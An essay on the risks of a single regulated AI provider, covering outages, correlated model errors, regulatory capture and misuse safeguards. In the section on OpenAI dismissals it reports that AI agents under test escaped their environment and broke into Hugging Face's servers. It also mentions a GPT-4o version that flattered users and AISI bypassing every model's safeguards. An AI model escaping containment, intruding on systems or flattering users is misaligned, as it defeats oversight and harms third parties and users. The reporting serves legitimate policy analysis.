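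CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence. A rough calculation shows that they could have been. If disruptions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok's developer were unrelated and as frequent as in Wu's registry, all three would be disrupted at the same time for about 22 minutes a year. Coincidence is less likely than this figure suggests because most entries in the registry were less serious than these outages, though the tendency of faults to cluster in busy working hours makes it more likely.

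Twice in 2025, a fault at one company disrupted many services that relied on it. On October 20, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Many other AWS services relied on that database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage took down Perplexity, an AI search company, as well as Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and several British banks. Four weeks later Cloudflare, which screens and carries traffic for many websites, sent its servers a configuration file too large for their software, which crashed. ChatGPT and Claude run on different models and mostly different computers, but both used Cloudflare, so many people couldn't reach either one.

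### Many models from one company

A single fault can affect many of a provider's models at once, so having several models from one provider is not the same as having several independent suppliers. At 9:49 UTC on November 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reported errors on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models. The fault affected the website, the API and both of Anthropic's main work tools. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a page on an independent tracking site, records that Anthropic found the cause within nine minutes and introduced a fix ten minutes later. Service was normal again after 78 minutes. The updates did not state the cause.

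Many requests still succeeded that morning, but a company that used Opus and kept Haiku as a backup would have found both unreliable. It could have switched to OpenAI or Google, but if there had been only one provider, it would have had to wait.

People can also lose access to a model that is working properly. On September 29, Anthropic cleared a burst of errors within 36 minutes, but a second fault stopped many people from signing in or starting new conversations. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) advised, "If you're signed in, please don't sign out." In November, a failure at Microsoft broke Claude's access to customers' Outlook mail and calendars for more than 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Status* (2026). During a separate fault the same week, customers' scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late or not at all.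 Such failures can go unnoticed for longer than a chatbot outage, which users notice immediately, because nobody may be watching when an overnight task fails to start.

### Telephones and power grids

AT&T's long-distance network failed in a similar way on January 15, 1990, six years after the break-up of the Bell System. The previous month AT&T had loaded new software into all 114 of its long-distance switches. On the afternoon of the failure, a switch in New York detected a minor fault, paused for a few seconds to reset and began sending calls again. The new calls signalled to neighbouring switches that it had recovered, and they updated their records. If a second call arrived within about a hundredth of a second, a programming error scrambled the neighbour's data and made it reset too. When the neighbour recovered, its own calls did the same to other switches.

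Switches across the country kept resetting for nine hours, and about half of the calls on the network failed. Each switch had a backup processor, but the backup ran the same software. Engineers restored service by reducing the number of messages between switches. During the outage, callers who knew the access code of a rival such as MCI could dial through its network, which few could have done before there was competition in long-distance service.

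Separate companies can fail together if they use the same supplier. On one day in June 1991, millions of people around Washington and Los Angeles lost telephone service. Their local telephone companies had been independent since 1984, but both used signalling equipment from the same manufacturer, which had changed a few lines of the equipment's software without repeating the full tests.

These failures led the Federal Communications Commission to require outage reports starting in 1992. A telephone company had to notify the commission quickly of any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and could affect 50,000 customers, a threshold soon lowered to 30,000. Within 30 days the company had to explain the cause and how it would prevent a repeat. The same rule for AI would supply the causes missing from 95 percent of the reports in Wu's registry. In 2004 the commission extended its rules to mobile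 telephones but made the reports confidential, fearing that terrorists could use them. A commission overseeing AI could publish a summary of each cause and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

The electricity industry accepted binding rules only after a larger disaster. On August 14, 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, so its operators did not realise that their power lines were failing. Three major lines sagged into trees and shut off, and the power they had been carrying overloaded other lines. Hundreds of companies ran the grid, but their lines were physically connected, so the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

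Investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of the industry's voluntary reliability standards. In 2005 Congress made such standards compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and regulators began enforcing them in 2007. One basic standard, known as N−1, requires operators to run the grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of any one major line or power station. A similar standard could require an AI provider to keep serving customers after losing any one data centre, network supplier or sign-in system.

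### What the law requires of critical suppliers

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union have already written rules for technology companies on which many banks depend. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could destabilize the financial system. Since January 2025, British rules have required any designated supplier to identify the people and systems behind its services, test whether it could keep those services running through a severe disruption, and report serious incidents to its regulators and customers. A year later, a parliamentary committee found that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers and urged it to designate the main AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026.

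The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, places duties on both financial firms and their technology suppliers. Banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. European authorities also supervise the most critical suppliers directly. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

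The first list of critical suppliers under DORA, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. It also left out Cloudflare, whose network failed the day the list came out. Both laws exist to protect the financial system, so they would do little for a hospital.

With a single AI provider, a bank could not fully comply with DORA's requirement for an exit plan. It could plan to return to older software or human staff, but only if it had kept them. Because there would be no other provider to switch to, a regulator would have to supervise the provider much more closely than under these laws.

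### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Dependence on one provider is also dangerous while its service is running. Suppose a model misreads a new tax rule and makes the same mistake on 100,000 of ten million returns. A taxpayer who asked it to check the work would probably get the same answer again. Accountants also make mistakes, but different ones, and a dispute between two of them can reveal an error.

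A bad update can spread just as widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike's customers knew immediately that something was wrong, whereas OpenAI took days to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people all over the world had used it by then.

Theft of the model would be another shared risk. A thief could search for inputs that fool the model without the provider noticing the failed attempts, then use those inputs against every organisation that relied on it.

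Having competing providers protects less against errors than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions to 37 language models. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers to each question, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

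*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer. In one test, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any connection. Labs train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, which may explain part of the agreement.

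Even software written separately can fail together. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, then ran a million tests on each version. Several versions failed on the same test far more often than would happen by chance, because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

Comparing models still has some value. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so for about five in six of the best model's mistakes, another model had the correct answer, though perhaps sometimes by luck.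 A vote cannot pick out that answer, but a lawyer who sees two models disagree knows to check. With a single provider, she would lose that warning unless she had an open-weight model to compare.

### Whether a monopolist could afford to be reliable

A defender of regulated monopoly could reply that a firm protected from competition can pay for reliability that competing firms neglect. The Bell System supports this. Its engineers designed their first electronic switches to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, or less than 0.001 percent of the time. Commissions let Bell recover the cost of duplicate equipment from its customers. AI companies have strong rivals, and their services are down hundreds of times as much as Bell's design target allowed.

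Rate-of-return regulation can reward a provider for building spare data centres, while a price cap would need to be paired with a reliability standard. Either way, spare capacity would be fairly cheap. Suppose a provider spends $5 billion a year on research and $5 billion on running its models in five equal data centres. To maintain full service after losing one, it would need a quarter more capacity, which would add about $1.25 billion to its $10 billion annual spending. Separating services within the firm may also help. Claude for Government had no recorded downtime over the summer while Anthropic's other services were down for many hours, although it probably had fewer users and less demand.

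But the failures of 1990 and November 2026 spread through shared or identical systems, so more copies of them would not have stopped the failures. Protecting against a flaw in the model itself requires a second model, developed by a different team using different methods. In this example that would cost up to another $5 billion a year, as much as the monopoly was supposed to save by avoiding duplicate research. Even then, both teams would work for the same managers and might share the same blind spots.

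Some precautions cost much less. The provider could release each update to a small share of customers first and wait before extending it to hospitals and banks. It could keep the previous model running at separate sites with a separate sign-in system, so customers could return to it within minutes. The commission could order drills in which the provider switched off a data centre without warning its own operations staff. These measures would prevent many stoppages, but they would not catch an error that the old and new models shared.

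Essential services could also keep a backup that the provider doesn't control. A hospital could run an open-weight model on its own computers for its most urgent work and accept somewhat worse answers during an outage. It would have to test the model regularly on real tasks, as it tests its emergency generator, and train staff to work without any AI if both systems failed.

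## Who controls the regulator

A price cap or a reliability standard protects customers only if the commission enforces it, and the firm has good reason to discourage enforcement. Economists have several explanations for how this pressure leads to regulatory capture.

### Many small losses and one large gain

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year is worth $500 million a year to a single provider, which could sensibly spend tens of millions to keep it. A customer who spent an evening studying the rule would lose more than $5 worth of time, and if she got it repealed, almost all of the savings would go to other customers.

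Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks. They also tended to do so where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, because trucks posed little threat to those railways.

Sam Peltzman pointed out in 1976 that officials also need customers' votes, so they balance customers' interests against the company's. At the hypothetical waterworks, cutting the monopoly price of $2.95 by 50 cents would cost the owner about $600,000 a year and benefit customers by about $3.4 million. Raising the break-even price of $1.40 by 50 cents would earn the owner about $3.3 million a year and cost customers about $4.7 million. An official who cares twice as much about the owner's dollars as about the customers' would approve both changes and end up with a price in between.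 On this view, most capture is partial, and customers can still be better off than with no regulator.

### Paying for silence

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added in 1991 that a regulator can sell favours mainly when it knows something the legislature doesn't. Suppose the provider could earn $20 million by pretending that its unit cost is $6 when it is $4. If the commission's engineers discover the truth, their silence is worth up to $20 million to the provider. The provider can rarely pay them in cash, so suppose each dollar it spends on another reward, such as a comfortable job later, is worth only 50 cents to them. The legislature then has to make honesty worth at least $10 million to the engineers, or make the secret less valuable to the provider.

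A government can make capturing the regulator less valuable by repaying the provider's actual costs, because a firm that can't keep its savings gains little by hiding them. A price cap rewards efficiency by letting the provider keep its savings, but this also makes a friendly official more valuable at the next review. Laffont and Tirole concluded that a government worried about capture should accept weaker incentives to cut costs.

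### Jobs and expertise

Officials who hope to work for the firm may go easy on it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But officials can also impress a future employer by being formidable opponents. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers who left the American securities regulator to defend companies had generally been tougher beforehand. The exception was lawyers who joined firms in Washington specialising in the regulator's business, who had been more lenient.

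Britain had a dispute of this kind in 2026 over Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. In September he announced that he was taking a job at Anthropic and meant to remain as chair. The chair of the Commons science committee called the job a global lobbying role and the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied that officials had known since July 31 and had agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford resigned two days after the committee's letter but stayed until November to allow a handover. ARIA doesn't regulate anyone, and nobody showed that he had favoured Anthropic, so the case mainly shows how few people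 move between government and the labs with the knowledge both want.

A regulator can also adopt the firm's views without expecting a reward, because the firm's engineers are the only experts it hears from. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes lawmakers who want rules because the public is anxious about AI, but who lack expertise and turn to the companies they mean to regulate. This would be worse with a single provider, because an official who doubted its account of what is technically possible would have no rival to ask, whereas today an official who doubts OpenAI can ask Google.

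### House Bill 6

Ohio provides an unusually well-documented case. A subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy had two ageing nuclear plants that were losing money. Beginning in 2017, the companies gave about $60 million to a political group secretly controlled by Larry Householder, a state legislator. He used it to elect allies, who made him speaker of the Ohio House in 2019. That July the legislature passed House Bill 6, which promised the plants about $1 billion. The law also subsidised two old coal plants and protected FirstEnergy's revenue if its customers used less electricity.

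The nuclear subsidy would have cost a household up to 85 cents a month, the sort of small loss Stigler had in mind. Some Ohioans still tried to force a referendum on the law, and Householder's group used FirstEnergy's money to defeat them.

FirstEnergy also paid $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo, a lawyer and lobbyist, shortly before the governor appointed him to head the state's utility commission. According to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026), prosecutors allege that in return he helped draft and advance House Bill 6. Later in 2019 the commission cancelled a rate case, due in 2024, that might have forced FirstEnergy to lower its prices.

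Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020. In 2021, FirstEnergy admitted making both payments and paid a $230 million penalty, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge against it if it kept to the terms of the deal. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. As of June 2026, he was serving a 20-year sentence. Another defendant received five years, and two who cooperated with prosecutors were awaiting sentencing. Randazzo died while facing charges.

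The case against the executives is unresolved. Ohio tried FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, in early 2026. The jury could not agree after nine days, partly because jurors disagreed about whether Randazzo counted as a public official when he received the money. In June a grand jury indicted both men again, on 22 counts between them, while their lawyers were asking the judge to acquit them on the first set of charges.

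Customers never paid the nuclear subsidy. Ohio's attorney general and two cities sued, and a judge blocked the charge in December 2020, days before it was due to appear on bills. The legislature repealed the charge and the revenue guarantee the following spring. The coal subsidies drew less attention and lasted until 2025.

### When commissions rule against firms

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think scholars diagnose capture far too readily. They ask scholars to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. By that standard, Ohio's legislature was captured in 2019. A regulator that quickly approves a large drug company's applications might not be captured, because an experienced company may submit better applications.

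Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which wastes only part of regulation's benefit. Abolishing the agency makes sense only under strong capture. They think that weak capture is much more common and that good institutions can limit it.

Even commissions with a bad history sometimes rule against powerful firms. In November 2025 Ohio's commission, which Randazzo had led five years earlier, ordered FirstEnergy's local utilities to pay about $250 million in penalties and refunds for conduct connected with the scandal. In December 2023 the Illinois commission rejected the long-term grid plan of ComEd, a Chicago utility that had admitted trying to influence the speaker of the state's House by giving jobs and contracts to his associates. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions approve lower returns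 than utilities request, but this is weaker evidence of independence, since a utility that expects a cut can ask for more than it wants.

### Lobbying and elections

AI companies spend very little on lobbying compared with their income. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as before, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* figures. That was about 2 cents for every $100 of its revenue. OpenAI's spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million. Older technology firms such as Meta spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

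Much more money went into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, their executives and investors gave before the November midterms. Most of the recipients were super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Some of this money funded opposing sides. Leading the Future, a network funded largely by an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, opposes strict regulation. Public First, to which Anthropic gave $20 million, supports stronger safety rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. Leading the Future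 opposed him, Public First supported him, and he lost.

Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that in competitive races most of their money backed losing candidates. Voters had heard a great deal about AI by the election. FirstEnergy had spent its money on state legislative primaries and a bill that few people followed, and a commission's rate cases would get even less attention.

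A single provider would have no rival to fund opposition to it before the regulator. Its largest customers might provide some of that opposition, since hospital chains and software companies have enough at stake to hire lawyers, as factories do in electricity rate cases. But they may settle for a discount that small customers pay for. Korinek and Vipra warn, according to Economic Policy's summary, that AI monopolies could become powerful enough to steer regulation and deregulation to their own benefit.

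### Rules that keep rivals out

In *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, the columnist Ann Coulter (2026) accuses AI companies of exaggerating danger to get rules that only they can afford. Complying with a rule is largely a fixed cost, so it burdens small firms most. She cites Stigler and the airlines that warned for decades that competition would make flying unsafe.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, and that the California safety law it supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Sam Altman of OpenAI had likewise told the Senate in 2023 that licensing should apply only to the most powerful models, to avoid burdening smaller companies.

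The reply is persuasive for rules like California's, which mostly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A firm that can raise billions of dollars for chips can afford to comply. The reply is less persuasive for stronger measures, such as the legal speed limit on self-improving AI that Amodei has since proposed. Followers could catch up if the limit applied only at the frontier, but a limit that applied equally to every lab would protect whichever lab was ahead when the law took effect, even if the reasons for it were sincere.

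Some company leaders want the industry to help run its own regulator. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency. When such a body has many members, competitors can at least police each other, but a provider that was the only member would be supervising itself.

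### What an outside evaluator could publish

A regulator can also lose control if the firm decides what it may see or repeat, even if it takes no money from the firm and has no sympathy for it. The closest thing to a resident inspector at an AI lab in 2026 was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

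METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

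The arrangement still produced findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic added that it was plausible the true figure was higher than 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier report for counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no."

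In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many friends at the labs, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

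METR has been open about how needing access affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, it let any of them withdraw without the public finding out. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. By Carpenter and Moss's test, METR does not look captured, because it has repeatedly criticised the companies. But it can only criticise what it sees, and a company that disliked the criticism could end its access.

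Redaction also does more harm here than it would at a waterworks, where any competent accountant can check a pumping bill. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced AI might escape human control, so expert opinion can't be taken on trust. Other scientists need the evidence to check whether METR read it correctly.

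A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, 2026. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the evidence, but not a reason to withhold it from Parliament. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

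Utility commissions have long been able to demand any record that bears on a rate case while keeping trade secrets out of the public file. Lawyers and experts for customers can usually read the secret material if they sign a nondisclosure agreement. A similar rule for AI would let experts who disagreed with METR check its work without revealing Anthropic's trade secrets to competitors.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

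An overseer also depends on employees being willing to talk to it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published its report in August. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

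*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

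The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share a file he should have withheld. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened, because OpenAI has not released the evidence. The researchers also worried that colleagues would now be afraid to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, since nobody outside the investigation knows which disclosures were allowed.

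California's safety law protects some lab employees who report serious dangers to public authorities or to managers who can act on them. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. If a commission sent in its own inspectors, the law could protect anyone who spoke to them honestly, and a tribunal with access to the documents could examine a disputed dismissal.

### Safeguards and their weak points

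Most American states fund a consumer advocate, an office with lawyers and accountants who represent customers in rate cases. This addresses Stigler's problem, because the office studies the rules on customers' behalf. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that commissions allowed utilities lower returns in states with an advocate. But legislatures control these offices' budgets, and Ohio cut its advocate's by about half in 2011, eight years before House Bill 6. If a fixed levy on the AI provider's sales funded the advocate, its budget would be harder to cut quietly.

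Public hearings make a firm give its reasons, but they work poorly if only the firm has the documents. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a session on AI security for October 13 (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). By early December, the committee still did not have METR's full report.

Judges are harder for a firm to influence than a commission it deals with every week. In Ohio, a court stopped the nuclear charge while the legislature was still defending it. But firms can also use the courts against a regulator. In 2025, Connecticut's largest utilities sued theirs, alleging that its chair, Marissa Gillett, was making decisions alone. Gillett had been unusually strict with the utilities, and she resigned later that year. Judges also tend to accept a commission's technical findings, so they offer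 little protection against a commission that has misunderstood the technology.

Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do after they leave. American federal law, for example, bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. A longer ban would make future jobs a weaker reward, but it would deter the engineers a commission most needs unless the commission paid them while they waited. It would not have stopped the payment to Randazzo, because he received the money before he took office. Addressing such payments would require new commissioners to disclose past payments from the firm.

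Auditors' independence depends on who chooses and pays them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, they instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Illinois will soon require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, which leaves the choice of auditor with the developer. A commission overseeing one provider could assign auditors itself, though so few people understand frontier models that it would keep drawing on the same small group.

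Without technical staff of its own, a commission can't tell a good audit from a bad one. The American nuclear regulator places its own inspectors at every nuclear power station and moves them after several years so that they don't become too attached to the station. Amodei has compared METR's role to that of government supervisors who work inside banks. However, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors were reluctant to challenge the banks.

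### A government that needs the provider

These safeguards weaken if the government can't function without the company. A commission's strongest threat is to take away the company's right to operate, but if hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces all run on its models, doing so would harm the state almost as much as the company. The company could also threaten to withdraw from a small country that regulated it strictly. In 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead of paying publishers under a new law. Losing an AI service would do far more harm.

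Dependence also encourages private bargains. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the Trump administration restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 and lifted both restrictions within weeks through informal negotiation. A government that was also the provider's largest customer could secretly trade lenient regulation for cheaper service or looser terms of use. The law could require the government to publish any such agreement, with a delay for military secrets.

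The commission itself would be at risk if its staff used the provider's model to read the provider's accounts. A biased or faulty answer could shape the investigation, and the provider could learn from its records what the staff were looking for. Running an open-weight model on the commission's own computers would keep the queries private and make biased or faulty answers less of a risk, though that model would probably be less capable than the system it was helping to supervise.

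Ohio could not close FirstEnergy because customers needed its electricity, but prosecutors fined the company and charged individuals while it kept supplying power. Refunds, damages and prison sentences could also be used against an AI provider without interrupting its service. They work best when people outside the government can start a case. A consumer advocate with its own income and a right to sue would not need a minister's permission, and a judge could order the provider to hand over its records. The government could still cut the advocate's income or change the law to overrule the judge, so these protections would be most secure if the legislature passed them before the state came to depend on the provider.

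## Whether one provider reduces misuse

A government that depends on one AI company would struggle to discipline it, but might find it easier to control the company's customers. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can now try several competing firms. If only one firm sold advanced AI, a person it turned away would have no other seller to try, but as of 2026 they could still download a capable model from somewhere else.

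### The case for one gatekeeper

Safeguards against misuse vary widely between AI companies. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them by trying to bypass them. In tests up to 2025, it bypassed the safeguards of every system it examined, but some systems took far more work than others. Experts needed about forty times as long to get help with biological misuse from one leading model as from another released six months earlier. AISI found almost no link between a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards, which depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them.

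When there are several providers, attackers can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. Suppose four providers each stop 95 of every 100 attackers and a fifth stops only 60. Attackers who know this will go to the fifth, and 40 of every 100 will succeed however much the other four spend on safeguards. If there were only one provider and it stopped 95 of every 100, five would succeed.

A single provider could also detect some abuse that several competing firms would miss. When a person splits a harmful project among several firms, each firm sees only one part, which may look innocent. A single provider would receive all the requests and could connect them. Its bans would also be harder to escape, since a user banned by one of several firms can open an account with another.

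Competition may also weaken safeguards, because customers dislike refusals and can switch to a firm with looser filters. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rush to market gives leading labs a reason to under-report risks. The researchers also consider concentration dangerous, and several of them work for a company that directs customers' requests among many models.

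Rivalry can also improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the leading labs, points out that competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Amazon, which builds its own models but is also an investor in Anthropic, found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. A legal minimum standard could also deal with the weakest supplier. If the fifth provider had to stop 95 out of 100 attackers, as the others do, abusers would gain little by choosing it.

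### The unilateralist's curse

Labs that all mean well can still release dangerous things too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. The landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting little harm and some hunting, and the rabbits ruined large areas of farmland. Everyone else's restraint could not prevent the damage once one person had underestimated it.

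In their model, several agents each consider a step that would affect everybody, such as releasing an AI model with advanced skills in biology. Each estimates the step's value to society, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the step is in fact harmful, and each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them acts is

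1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the true value of a release is −1 and each lab estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each lab then has a 16 percent chance of approving the harmful release, which is also the overall chance of a release if there is only one lab. With five labs, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent, even though none of them is greedy or careless.

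A single provider would more often make the opposite mistake of withholding a release that would do good. If the release has a value of +1, one lab wrongly withholds it 16 percent of the time, while five independent labs would all withhold it only about once in 10,000 cases.

Even in this model, having the labs vote on releases works better than merging them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one of several ways for agents to defer to the group. If five labs voted on each release and kept to the result, they would approve the harmful one only 3 percent of the time and reject the good one just as rarely, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. American microbiologists did something comparable in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until a conference the following February agreed on guidelines. Antitrust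 law limits what competitors may agree among themselves, so AI labs might need a regulator to hold the vote. Voting would also help less if the labs tended to make the same mistakes, as their models often do.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and a vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, uses this concession to argue that acting alone has mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. History is also a weak guide to biological weapons, because in most of those cases society could limit the damage if the dissident was wrong.

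### Five small lapses or one large one

The same formula applies to accidents. Suppose each of five providers has a 5 percent chance each year of a serious lapse, such as a fault that leaves its safeguards useless for several weeks. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent

A single provider with the same record would have a 5 percent chance.

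This comparison leaves out how much harm each lapse does. A single provider would serve five times as many people as each of the five. If harm grows in proportion to the number of people served, a lapse at the single provider does five times as much harm, and the expected harm is the same with one provider or five. Some kinds of harm grow more slowly than that, and others grow faster. The table assumes that a lapse at a provider serving everybody causes 100 units of harm.

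| How damage grows with a firm's reach | Example | Expected yearly damage, five firms | Expected yearly damage, one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | One group gets the help it needs to start a pandemic | 25 | 5 |
| In proportion | A thief copies customers' private records | 5 | 5 |
| With the square | Attackers turn AI agents against hospitals, banks and power companies at once | 1 | 5 |

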